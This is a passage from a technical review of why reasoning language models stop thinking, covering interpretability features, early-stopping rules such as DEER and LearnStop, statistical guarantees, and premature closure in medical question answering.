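| Raising the logits of the typical words | 41% | 49% |
| Inserting a written instruction | 43% | 51% |
| Steering with an average difference between examples | 62% | 72% |
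| Steering with one feature | 76% | 87% |

Features did better than the word list used to find them, so they must promote more than those words. But Fang and colleagues steered at the last layer, where the added direction can affect little or no further computation. The features must therefore act mainly by making certain tokens more likely, after which the model continues from the text it has written. Redirecting wrong responses this way still corrected enough of them to raise accuracy by 7 percentage points.

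The five strategies did not include ending the reasoning, but the same selection method could cover it if the stop token were added to the word list. Judges would not be needed, because software can detect a stop.

Suppressing features has had less orderly results. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, compared a 7-billion-parameter distilled model's normal thinking with a mode that leaves the trace empty. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on layer 13 for each mode. Thinking relied on a few very active features, whatever the difficulty of the problem. Without thinking, activity was more spread out and depended more on difficulty. Cheng and colleagues then suppressed each of the three most active thinking features, only while the model was inside its trace:

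| Suppressed feature | Change in length | Change in markers such as "wait" and "maybe", per 1,000 tokens | Responses that kept a boxed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28634 | +454% | +34.2 | 0% |
| 4416 | +410% | −19.4 | 10% |
| 8893 | +107% | −4.3 | 0% |

The longer text was also less informative. Suppressing feature 28634 reduced the share of distinct words by 63%, though partly because longer texts repeat more words. Cheng and colleagues describe the extra length as compensation for the blocked feature. A simpler explanation is that the suppression damaged the network. Removing one of the largest components of an activation can disturb almost everything the network does next, and heavily pruned models also fall into loops and fail to stop. Suppressing equally active features with no apparent link to reasoning would help distinguish the two explanations. The current result does not show that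 any of the three features normally helps to end a trace.

### Do the features follow words or reasoning?

A feature named "backtracking" may only detect the word "wait". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that the sparsity of these autoencoders encourages such features. Suppose every trace contains a cue word that adds 1 to the activation along one direction, while the reasoning, which varies from trace to trace, adds 0.1 along each of 100 other directions. The two contributions have the same total squared length. A typical sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the strength along each direction and sets any negative result to zero. If that amount is 0.2, the cue word keeps a strength of 0.8, and all 100 reasoning components become zero.

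Ma and colleagues tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, then added to the web text a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature. Between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active, counting weak effects and using the most successful of several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 main combinations, between 23% and 66% of the features showed a large effect.

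For 248 features that passed, another language model tried to write text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and to paraphrase real reasoning so that it no longer activated the feature. It succeeded often enough that none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The test is demanding, with up to ten rounds of attempts per feature, and even a feature that everyone accepts as genuine might fail it. Most of the models studied were ordinary chat models. The result also doesn't rule out that groups of features represent reasoning together.

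A feature that seems to represent good reasoning may only indicate that the model has finished. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a feature dictionary on high-reward and low-reward responses and selected the features that separated the two. But all of the high-reward responses had closed their reasoning block, compared with 83% of the low-reward ones, and 99% of the high-reward responses contained a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. These two cues and response length were enough to separate the classes with an AUROC of 0.70.

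One reply is to build features from longer stretches of text. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over 32 to 512 tokens before training the dictionary. They give the example that finding a route blocked and deciding to try another is backtracking without the word "wait", whereas a request to wait by an entrance uses the word without backtracking. After they removed the cue words from passages of backtracking, their best feature still detected 66% of the passages, while features from two conventional dictionaries detected less than 5%. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) similarly encodes whole reasoning steps.

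Ma and colleagues' failures may therefore come partly from analysing one token at a time. However, Wang and colleagues used a base model, not a reasoning model, and averaging over at least 32 tokens is too coarse to show what changes at the token where a model stops.

Another reply is that a phrase such as "final answer" can itself cause a stop. If so, a feature that detects the phrase correctly explains the stop, and labeling that feature "the model has finished checking" is a mistake. Ma and colleagues tested what the features represent, which is a separate question from what effects they have. In their small steering test, amplifying two of the three features cut GPQA accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6% for one and 20.2% for the other, so a feature can have a large effect even if it doesn't represent reasoning.

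### Checking the descriptions

Language models write the descriptions because there are too many features, tens of thousands, for people to describe them all. One model reads passages that activate a feature and proposes a description. A second model then uses only that description to identify new passages that activate the feature. In Hu and colleagues' study, the second model was right for 82–84% of passages when the test used each feature's strongest activations and 69–73% when it used randomly drawn activations, compared with 50% for guessing. The result for random activations is more relevant to explaining a particular stop, because the features involved may not be at their strongest.

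Describing a feature by the text immediately around it can also miss its role. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *ADAG* that beyond the first three layers, the preceding eight tokens rarely explain a neuron's activity well. Their method groups neurons that depend on similar earlier tokens and have similar effects on the output. One language model describes each group, and another predicts the group's behaviour from the description. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual values.

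On questions such as the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the automatic descriptions of what activated eight groups scored 0.77 on average, and human labels scored 0.78. For the groups' effects on the output, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the human labels 0.65. The automatic method had an advantage in this comparison because it generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the best score. It did worse than people on a group that promotes "Austin", scoring 0.44 against 0.67 for what activated the group. An account of stopping would most need to describe groups like this one, which promote one particular token.

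Working with neurons avoids the reconstruction error altogether. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the same four researchers measured how well a small set of neurons C reproduces a behaviour:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m is a difference between two logits, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron held at its average. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to a perfect score of 1 on a task of choosing between singular and plural verbs. The stop margin is also a difference between two logits, so the measure would apply to it directly.

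### The missing account of the stop token

Searches on 6 December 2026 found no study that explains the stop token itself in terms of named features. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) analyses the margin of the token that ends a sequence, but in recurrent networks that copy a sequence a set number of times.

Research on line breaks, another structural token, may be the best template for naming the causes of a stop. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes features in a model's later layers that combine the number of characters left in a line with the length of the likely next word. Some promote a line break when the word will not fit, and others suppress it when the word will fit. Similarly, one group of features might promote a stop when a stated answer matches a calculation, and another might suppress it while work remains.

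Qwen3-1.7B would be a good model to study because the forum post already provides matched cases, in which the inserted sentence contains either the settled answer or another number. Researchers could train transcoders on complete traces and build an attribution graph for the stop margin in each case. They would need to oversample the stops, because a dictionary could fail to represent them with almost no increase in its average error. In Hu and colleagues' training data, 50,000 traces contained about 380 million tokens, so roughly one token in 7,600 was a stop.

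Researchers would first check whether the rebuilt model reproduces the stop margin at those positions, and how much of the margin comes from the reconstruction error. They would then describe the features that differ between matched cases and test the descriptions on new traces, including reworded conclusions and medical questions. Comparing text before and after the stop token would be a poor shortcut, because Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that the active features in DeepSeek-R1 change strongly between the trace and the response anyway.

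Intervening in the original model would be the decisive test. If a "stated answer matches the calculation" feature causes stops, switching it off at natural stops should make the model continue, and switching it on after a wrong number should make it stop. Random features of equal strength should have neither effect. If this worked, a teacher could read a cause in ordinary words. If most of the margin instead came from the reconstruction error, or from hundreds of features with nothing recognisable in common, the cause would have no short name.

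## Does ending the thinking from outside work?

An operator can end a model's thinking without knowing why the model would have stopped by itself. The software only has to insert the stop token at a suitable point. But finding that point with little compute is difficult, and some models keep reasoning after the stop token.

### Two rules in four parts

DEER and Dynasor, two rules that later studies often use for comparison, show how the four parts of a stopping rule work together. Nguyen and colleagues gave them these settings in an audit of early stopping:

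| Part | DEER | Dynasor |
|---|---|---|
| Where to check | At words such as "Wait" and "But" | Every 128 tokens |
| What to measure | The model's confidence in a trial answer | Agreement among the last five trial answers |
| When to accept | Confidence reaches 0.95 | At least four of the five match |
| How to stop | Insert the stop token | Insert the stop token |

*The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes DEER's check. The software adds a prompt for a boxed answer, the model writes a trial answer, and the software averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The audit used the geometric mean. For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90, the mean is (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.90)^(1/3) ≈ 0.953, which is high enough to end the thinking. If the last probability were 0.50, the mean would be 0.78 and the model would continue thinking.

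Dynasor comes from *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024), which treats a repeated answer as a sign of certainty, whether or not it is correct. The rule requires four matching answers, so it can end the thinking no sooner than 384 tokens after the first one.

An arithmetic problem shows how agreement can mislead. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, told Qwen3-32B that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and asked how old Allen will be in ten years. The correct answer is 109. The model thought for 1,060 tokens, and its trial answers along the way were:

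| Tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A rule that required two matching answers would have stopped after 128 tokens with the wrong answer, 99, which is Allen's present age. A rule that required three would have given the right answer, but only 36 tokens before the model finished. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), which fixed its range of window sizes and agreement levels before testing, argues that matching answers are not a safe signal for stopping.

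Confidence can mislead too, because models are often confident in wrong answers. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested DEER on five benchmarks. DEER cut Qwen3-8B's average output from 6,510 tokens to 4,532, while accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.3%. With Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, it cut tokens by 23–24% and accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

On MATH500, DEER used fewer tokens than full thinking but took longer in Xiang and colleagues' tests, at 4.2 seconds per problem compared with 3.1. Dong and colleagues found no such slowdown for rules that use trial answers. Their software reused the stored computation for the trace at every check, and response times fell in proportion to the number of tokens. Even with that reuse switched off, the time per token rose by at most 4%. The delay therefore probably depends more on the serving software than on the trial answers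 themselves.

### Reasoning that continues in the answer

A forced stop changes the text, but the model may carry on as if it were still thinking. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, measured how often a model wrote a second stop token after the software had inserted the first. They ran DEER and Dynasor on four models, and these are the averages over five benchmarks:

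| Model | Second stop token with DEER | With Dynasor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

The two 14-billion-parameter models differ greatly, so size alone cannot explain the rates. Differences in training may matter as well.

The text before the second stop token looks like ordinary reasoning. When R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved AIME problems with DEER, the affected responses had a median of 4,674 tokens and 22 uses of "Wait" before the second stop token, compared with medians of 463 tokens and zero uses after it.

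The problem occurred after token limits, DEER or Dynasor ended the thinking, but never after the model stopped on its own. It became more common as the software cut more of the trace. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with DEER on MATH500, the rate was low when DEER removed less than a fifth of the thinking and about 40% when it removed more than nine tenths. Among the affected responses, those that lost more thinking also tended to have longer continuations (correlation 0.67).

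Studies that count only thinking tokens can greatly overstate the saving from ending the thinking early. With DEER, QwQ-32B's average thinking fell from 4,868 tokens to 2,707, or by 44%. But its average answer grew from 636 tokens to 2,282, so the total fell by only 9%, not counting the tokens in any trial answers.

#### More attention to the stop token

In their work on SyncThink, Li and colleagues had suggested that most information passes from the reasoning to the answer through the stop token. Koh and colleagues suspected that an inserted stop token receives too little attention to end the reasoning. They tested this by changing the attention scores, which the network converts into weights with a softmax. At every position in the answer, they replaced the stop token's score s with

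s + α.

With α = 4, the stop token's weight relative to any other position becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as large.

For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with DEER, adding α to the stop token cut the rate of second stop tokens from 16.3% to 3.8% and the average answer from 1,252 tokens to 667. Average accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. Adding α to the marker that opens the trace, or to a token ten positions before the stop, gave no clear improvement. Adding it to the token just before the stop made the problem worse. These results are good evidence that attention to the stop token itself affects what the model does next.

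The average hides a loss in the responses that had continued reasoning:

| Benchmark | Affected responses | Their accuracy, before and after | Other responses | Their accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 99 | 91.9% → 79.8% | 401 | 86.3% → 89.5% |
| GSM8K | 44 | 84.1% → 68.2% | 1,275 | 91.5% → 93.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 18 | 77.8% → 72.2% | 180 | 50.6% → 52.2% |

On MATH500, the affected group lost about 12 correct answers and the other group gained about 13, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Koh and colleagues conclude that the reasoning the model continues in its answer partly makes up for what the rule removed, so in those cases the rule had stopped the thinking too soon. With Dynasor, which cuts more of the trace, the same change lowered the model's average accuracy from 74.0% to 70.0%.

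One simpler fix, adding a transition phrase before the stop token, worked about as well. It cut the rate of second stop tokens to 0.1% and the average answer to 444 tokens, with an accuracy of 74.6%. The phrase may work because it makes the forced stop resemble a natural one, which usually follows a concluding statement. Forbidding the second stop token did not work, because the model kept reasoning and could no longer mark the end of it. The average answer grew to 2,189 tokens and accuracy fell to 69.4%.

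The attention change had much less effect on QwQ-32B, where the figure fell from 33.9% to 28.0%. QwQ-32B also wrote a second stop token in about 60% of responses when the software skipped the thinking altogether, so for this model the cause may be a habit from training.

### Ten rules on the same traces

Nguyen and colleagues compared ten stopping rules on eight benchmarks, using five models with up to about 20 billion parameters. Each model thought about a question, and the software then replayed the stored trace for every rule. Any difference between rules therefore came from where they stopped the thinking and how the model answered at that point. The token count included the thinking, the final answer and all tokens generated for the checks.

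Their efficiency score compares a rule with an oracle. The oracle knows the correct answer and picks the smallest of 12 token limits at which the model gives it. For an accuracy target q, let C(q) be the cost per question at which correct answers first make up that share of all questions, counting from the cheapest question upwards. Then

efficiency at q = min(1, C_oracle(q) / C_rule(q)).

If the oracle reaches a target accuracy with questions that use up to 1,000 tokens and the rule needs questions that use up to 4,000, the efficiency at that target is 0.25. The efficiency is zero if the rule never reaches the target. The score is the average efficiency over 1,000 targets, spread evenly between the model's accuracy without thinking and the oracle's accuracy.

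The table shows seven of the rules on mathematics and science. Each cell gives the average accuracy and the efficiency score:

| Rule | What it measures | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full thinking) | – | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| Statistical Early Exit | Uncertainty | 82.4%; 0.19 | 80.2%; 0.15 |
| PUMA | Redundant steps, then trial answers | 79.9%; 0.28 | 65.1%; 0.11 |
| DEER | Confidence in a trial answer | 77.3%; 0.38 | 68.6%; 0.22 |
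| EntroCut | Entropy | 77.3%; 0.38 | 70.0%; 0.27 |
| Dynasor | Agreement of trial answers | 70.9%; 0.29 | 51.9%; 0.08 |
| Thought Calibration | Activations | 66.1%; 0.22 | 30.8%; 0.02 |
| TERMINATOR | Activations | 45.0%; 0.09 | 57.2%; 0.08 |

Statistical Early Exit kept the full accuracy but saved few tokens. DEER and EntroCut scored much higher for efficiency on GPT-OSS-20B but lost five percentage points of accuracy. On Qwen3.5-4B, they lost 10 to 12 points. No rule was consistently best. Six of the ten rules had the highest score for at least one model on mathematics and science and on programming, and no score exceeded 0.468.

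These results depend on the settings used as well as on the rules themselves. The audit used one set of thresholds for all models, although the best threshold can differ greatly between models, as it did for ThinkBrake. DTSR, Xiang and colleagues' rule, has the model rate how sufficient its reasoning is from 0 to 100. With a threshold of 100, it saved 29–35% of the tokens on Qwen3 models with almost no loss of accuracy. The audit used a threshold of 80 and a different way of asking for the rating, and accuracy on Qwen3.5-4B fell to 52.9%.

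The oracle also has an unfair advantage because it gets 12 tries at each question. When there are only two possible answers, as in the factual test HaluEval, one of those tries will often be right by luck. Guan and colleagues calculated similar limits from their repeated trial answers. With hindsight and a separate stopping point for every trace, 14.2% of the usual thinking budget would match the accuracy of full thinking. With one limit per question, it would take 35.0%. Existing rules could improve, but part of the gap between them and these limits comes from luck that no rule could use.

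#### Where early stopping works worst

Most rules performed worse on programming than on mathematics. The first 20 tokens of a program are often only imports and a function's name, which reveal little about whether the rest will work. Nguyen and colleagues therefore allowed 100 tokens for each check, but the best efficiency score was still below 0.15 for four of the five models.

On factual questions, stopping early could be worse than not thinking. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 52.4% without thinking and 56.9% with full thinking. When DEER stopped its thinking early, it scored 46.5% and still used more tokens than it did without thinking.

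### Right answers that turn wrong

A rule can stop the thinking too late as well as too early. To measure late stopping, Nguyen and colleagues took every correct answer that a rule produced and counted how often later attempts by other rules on the same trace were wrong. The rate was below 4% for GPT-OSS-20B on the three sets of mathematics problems, and the highest was 20.59%, for an 8-billion-parameter model on HaluEval.

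That number does not show that further thinking turned a fifth of the correct answers into wrong ones. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time wherever the software interrupts it. One in five attempts after a correct answer will then be wrong, even though the extra thinking changes nothing.

A second test separated real decline from this kind of noise. The researchers chose stopping points at random and sampled eight answers at each. They fitted a curve in which accuracy could rise or stay level but never fall, then compared the observed drops with those that random sampling would produce if accuracy followed that curve. The observed drops were larger by 1.17 percentage points on average and by 3.56 for GPT-OSS-20B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Extra thinking sometimes makes answers worse, but the average effect is small.

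In one of the TruthfulQA cases, the model first marked options A and B as correct. It then raised a possible exception for trade secrets, which cast doubt on A, and chose B alone. Its accuracy fell and did not recover at any later point tested.

Stopping too soon was the more common failure for most of the rules. In a review of 40 traces, 12 had stopped too early, and 8 of those first stated the correct result close to the point that separated failure from success. In the reviewed traces where correctness kept changing, 23 of 56 changes occurred while the candidate answer written in the trace stayed the same. A stable written answer therefore does not ensure that a forced answer will match it, which is a problem for rules based on agreement.

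### Does the remaining reasoning support the answer?

A correct answer can be hard to check if the stopping rule cuts off the reasoning that supports it. Nguyen and colleagues had another language model rate, from 10 to 100, how well the remaining reasoning supported the answer. They compared four rules with full thinking on four models and four benchmarks. Among correct answers, early stopping lowered the rating in 63 of the 64 comparisons. DEER lowered it by 4 to 27 points, with the largest drops on TruthfulQA.

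Some loss is unavoidable, because a shorter trace leaves out checks and alternatives. When the model stops early, more of its correct answers may also be lucky guesses. Even with full thinking, 49% of the poorly rated responses contained reasoning that contradicted the final answer. The ratings cover only the written argument, which may differ from the computation that produced the answer.

The audit also found signs of continued reasoning by searching the answers for words such as "wait" and for repeated thinking markers. These signs appeared in nearly half of the early stops for Qwen3.5-4B and almost never for GPT-OSS-20B. Searching for words is a crude test, since an answer can contain "actually" for other reasons, but the large difference between the models agrees with Koh and colleagues' results.

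### Reading activations or reading outputs

Rules that use activations, such as NEAT and the probe-based exits, can work without generating a trial answer, but they require access to the network and often a probe trained on similar questions. Rules that use outputs require only text and sometimes token probabilities. Their measurements are also easier to interpret, since anyone can see which answer the model gave and how often it changed.

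In the audit, the activation-based rules were less reliable than the others. With TERMINATOR, R1-Qwen3-8B scored 28.6% on mathematics and science, compared with 26.9% without thinking and 76.6% with full thinking. But the audit's researchers had retrained the probe on mathematics only. Nagle and colleagues' original probe was usually close to its target on Qwen3-8B, so the low score may be due to the retrained probe rather than the approach.

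Dong and colleagues compared the two kinds of rule more directly. Both used a logistic regression to estimate whether stopping would be safe. One read a single layer's activation at the latest token. The other, LearnStop, read eight features of the output, including the model's confidence in its trial answer, the stability of its answers and the number of tokens so far. With equally strict limits on harm, the savings for Qwen3-8B were:

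| Benchmark | Activations | Outputs | Fixed token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 14.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 18.9% | 26.0% | 31.1% |

The activations did worse here, but they were tested with a linear probe on a single token. A probe that uses the whole trace so far, like Boppana and colleagues' attention probe, might reverse the result.

The savings also depend on the price of each check. LearnStop makes up to 14 checks per question. If the operator has to resend the whole trace for each check, at a quarter of the output price, LearnStop saves nothing on either benchmark. The activation-based rule generates an answer only when it stops, and it still saves 9.5% on MATH500 and 14.7% on MMLU-Pro.

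### What a statistical guarantee covers

These savings don't show how often a rule will do harm on new questions. *Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a general method for finding settings that keep a chosen kind of error below a limit. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as the average of that error over future cases, and notes that the method works regardless of how good the underlying model is.

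Dong and colleagues apply it to early stopping. They call a question lost if the model would have answered it correctly after full thinking but answers wrongly after the early stop. The operator sets a limit on the share of lost questions, such as 5%, and collects calibration questions with known answers. For each version of the rule, the operator then computes

p = Pr[Bin(n, limit) ≤ k],

where n is the number of calibration questions and k is how many the rule lost. This is the probability of seeing so few losses if the true rate were exactly at the limit. If p is at most 0.05, the rule passes.

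Suppose an operator fixes a rule in advance and tests it on 300 independent questions, none of which it loses. If the true rate of loss were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rule loses at most about 1% of similar questions. A single loss would raise that bound to about 1.6%. Establishing a bound of 5% takes 59 questions with no losses, while a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

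The calculation fails if the operator tries many rules on the same 300 questions and keeps any that passes. With 20 rules that each lose 1% of questions, and independent results, the chance that at least one rule loses none of the 300 is 63%. Learn-then-Test avoids this by testing versions of a rule in an order fixed in advance, from most cautious to most aggressive, and stopping at the first failure. An unsafe version can be approved only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, so the chance of approving any unsafe version is at most 5%. The operator then uses the approved version that needs the least compute.

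The bound covers only harm from stopping early. If the model would have answered 20% of questions wrongly anyway, those errors do not count as losses. The bound also applies to the average across questions, so a type of question that makes up 0.5% of the total could go wrong every time while the overall rate stays below 1%.

#### When questions change

A guarantee applies only to questions like those in the calibration set. Dong and colleagues calibrated stopping rules on one benchmark to keep the average loss below 5%, then used them on another. LearnStop and a fixed token limit each exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 such transfers. Most failures came from switching to tasks that need longer thinking. When Qwen3-8B was switched from GSM8K to MATH500, both rules lost more than 21% of the questions. Recalibrating on the new task brought the average loss back below 5% in every case.

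Thought Calibration, a rule in the audit that sets its threshold with Learn-then-Test, may have failed in a similar way. Nguyen and colleagues ran it with a risk tolerance of 5%, but Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell by almost 50 points on mathematics and science. They prepared the rule on competition mathematics, so a guarantee from that data would not cover the science questions. A poorly retrained probe could also have contributed.

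An operator cannot detect such failures from the answers alone, because stopping the model early leaves no finished answer to compare with. To find them, someone has to let the model finish on a sample of questions with known answers.

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) proposes a method that needs no calibration set. It accumulates evidence for stopping as the trace grows and limits the probability of a false alarm at any point, so repeated checks do not weaken the bound. However, a false alarm is defined by the evidence in that trace, so limiting its probability is different from limiting the share of lost questions.

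### When is a fixed token limit enough?

A fixed token limit can carry the same guarantee as a learned rule, and it is often about as good. Dong and colleagues tested both in 15 combinations of model and benchmark, with at most 5% of questions lost. On average, the token limit saved 20.5% of the tokens and LearnStop saved 22.7%. The individual results varied much more:

| Benchmark and model | Token limit | LearnStop |
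|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| MATH500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, R1-Llama-8B | 30.2% | 23.9% |

The token limit does well on MMLU-Pro partly because the models get 18–41% of the questions wrong even with full thinking. Cutting those traces short cannot lose a correct answer, and a token limit cuts every long trace. On the mathematics problems, the Qwen3 models get only 3–8% wrong, so there is less to gain from cutting such traces.

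The token limit does badly on GPQA-Diamond because some correct answers settle late. For the slowest tenth of the questions that the Qwen3 models eventually got right, the answer settled only after about 6,000–7,500 tokens. A single limit has to be high enough for most of these, while LearnStop can stop the thinking sooner on easier questions.

Rules based on one signal did worse. Dong and colleagues let their procedure choose among four such rules, based on confidence, entropy, agreement and a jump in confidence. The chosen rule saved less than the token limit did in 13 of the 15 combinations, although it would have looked useful if compared only with full thinking. Each signal is sometimes strong for a wrong answer, so a rule needs a very cautious threshold to stay within 5% and therefore stops few traces early. The rules were simplified versions of DEER and Dynasor.

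The best choice also depends on how many lost questions the operator accepts. As the accepted share rose from 5% to 20%, the better method switched between the token limit and LearnStop at least once in 8 of the 15 combinations.

Retraining the model can save more tokens than ending its thinking from outside. AdaptThink, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to skip unnecessary thinking, used 56.3% fewer tokens on MATH500 than the original model and was slightly more accurate. The best stopping rule with a guarantee saved 24.9%. But on MMLU-Pro, AdaptThink wrongly answered 9.5% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, and it has no guaranteed limit on such errors.

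### A guarantee without an explanation

The Learn-then-Test guarantee depends on how many calibration questions a stopping rule loses, not on how the rule decides to stop. A limit of 2,048 tokens would get the same guarantee as a rule that detects a settled answer if both lost the same number of questions, even though the token limit would end the thinking for a reason unrelated to the question. Conversely, researchers could identify the exact cause of a stop without learning how often such stops lose a correct answer.

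We can fully explain from a log why the software forced a stop, for example because the model's confidence in its trial answer was 0.96 and the threshold was 0.95, but not why the model was that confident.

An operator can't tell from the log or the guarantee whether a particular stop did harm. To find out, they can have the model continue the stored trace from the stopping point several times and compare the answers. This uses at least as many tokens as the stop saved, so it is practical only for a sample of questions or for disputed answers.

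## What do healthcare and education need to know about a stop?

A doctor who stops considering alternatives and settles on a diagnosis before processing enough information may treat a patient for the wrong disease. This error is called premature closure. Graber and colleagues (2005) analysed 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* reports that cognitive mistakes contributed to about three quarters of them, and *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark for diagnostic conversations, reports that premature closure was the most common kind.

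A language model can stop too early in two ways. It can answer before asking for information it needs, or it can stop thinking before it has properly weighed the information it has. More thinking directly helps only with the second, since reasoning cannot supply the result of a blood test that nobody ordered. *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* notes that further analysis does not always improve even doctors' decisions.

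### Answering without enough information

The clearest figures on premature closure in models come from tests where information is missing. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They removed the correct option from medical exam questions and told the models they could decline to answer. The models still chose a wrong option about 70% of the time.

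Handler and colleagues also asked the models open-ended health questions that lacked important context. The models gave unjustifiably specific guidance in 73–96% of cases when the questions contained no obvious danger signs, and in 5–36% when the questions sounded urgent. The models seem to react to alarming words more reliably than to missing context.

A system prompt that encouraged caution cut the rate on the exam questions from about 70% to 48%. Four of the models stayed about as accurate on answerable questions, but Grok 3 became less accurate. Other language models judged the open-ended responses, so those rates are less certain than the multiple-choice ones.

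Handler and colleagues did not measure where any model's thinking ended, so the results don't show whether longer traces would have helped. A case in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) suggests why they might not. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, could request tests before giving a diagnosis, but it immediately diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any laboratory tests and missed the patient's acute leukaemia.

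*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that a model can have low confidence in a diagnosis and still give it, because its training favours responding. A hospital therefore needs to test separately whether the model asks for missing information and whether its answers are right.

### Does longer thinking improve medical answers?

Strong models gain little from extra thinking on exam questions. *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering* (Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of GPT-5 on 260 questions at different reasoning-effort settings. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2's fast and slower modes on 193 questions for doctors training in internal medicine, each asked three times.

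| Model | Less thinking | More thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (low and high effort) | 95.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5-mini (low and high effort) | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5-nano (low and high effort) | 77.3% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.2 (Instant and Thinking) | 94.8% | 97.2% |

For the full-size GPT-5, the difference is four questions out of 260. For GPT-5.2, Diyasena and colleagues counted a question as correct if the model got it right at least twice. Thinking did better on six questions and Instant on one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125). But an analysis of all the individual responses favoured Thinking, so its main advantage may be consistency. Scores were so high that the tests left little room to detect a benefit on harder cases.

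*Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models on 15 sets of 200 medical questions, with thinking limited to between 0 and 1,024 tokens or left unlimited. Thinking raised accuracy by 15–20% in small models and 5–10% in large ones. Most of the gain came within the first 256 tokens, and little came after 512.

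Bi and colleagues recommend token limits for different clinical uses and summarise their results in a formula in which accuracy rises by 0.08 × ln(tokens + 1). The formula is a poor guide for operators because, for a limit of 256 tokens, it predicts a gain of 0.08 × ln(257) ≈ 0.44, or 44 percentage points, more than twice what Bi and colleagues observed even in small models. The recommended limits also come from multiple-choice questions that already contain all the relevant information.

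Making a model continue past the point where it would have stopped is less promising. *m1* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on medical reasoning and found that accuracy stopped improving at a limit of about 4,000 thinking tokens. Replacing the stop token with "Wait" to prolong the thinking brought minimal improvement. One model correctly named the artery that keeps a horseshoe kidney from rising to its normal position, but when it was made to think again, it recalled a false fact and changed its answer.

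The researchers conclude that missing medical knowledge limits these models more than short reasoning does, because a model can recheck a calculation but cannot deduce a fact it never learned. Training may also contribute to the limit. Most of the example traces had around 1,000 tokens and few had more than 3,000, so the models had little practice with longer ones. *MedFact* (2025) found a similar problem in models that check Chinese medical texts. With longer thinking, the models were no more accurate and reported errors that were not in the texts.

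Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step can make it less accurate. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), MedGemma, a medical model, answered 4,183 questions. This instruction corrected 512 wrong answers but made 750 correct answers wrong. In one case, the model identified organophosphate poisoning and named the antidote, atropine, but kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

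#### Long traces as a warning sign

A long trace may indicate a doubtful answer even if the length did not cause the error. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 exam questions. The model's traces averaged 3,648 characters for the 93 correct answers and 8,118 for the seven wrong ones. The paper suggests 5,000 characters as a practical threshold for confidence in an answer.

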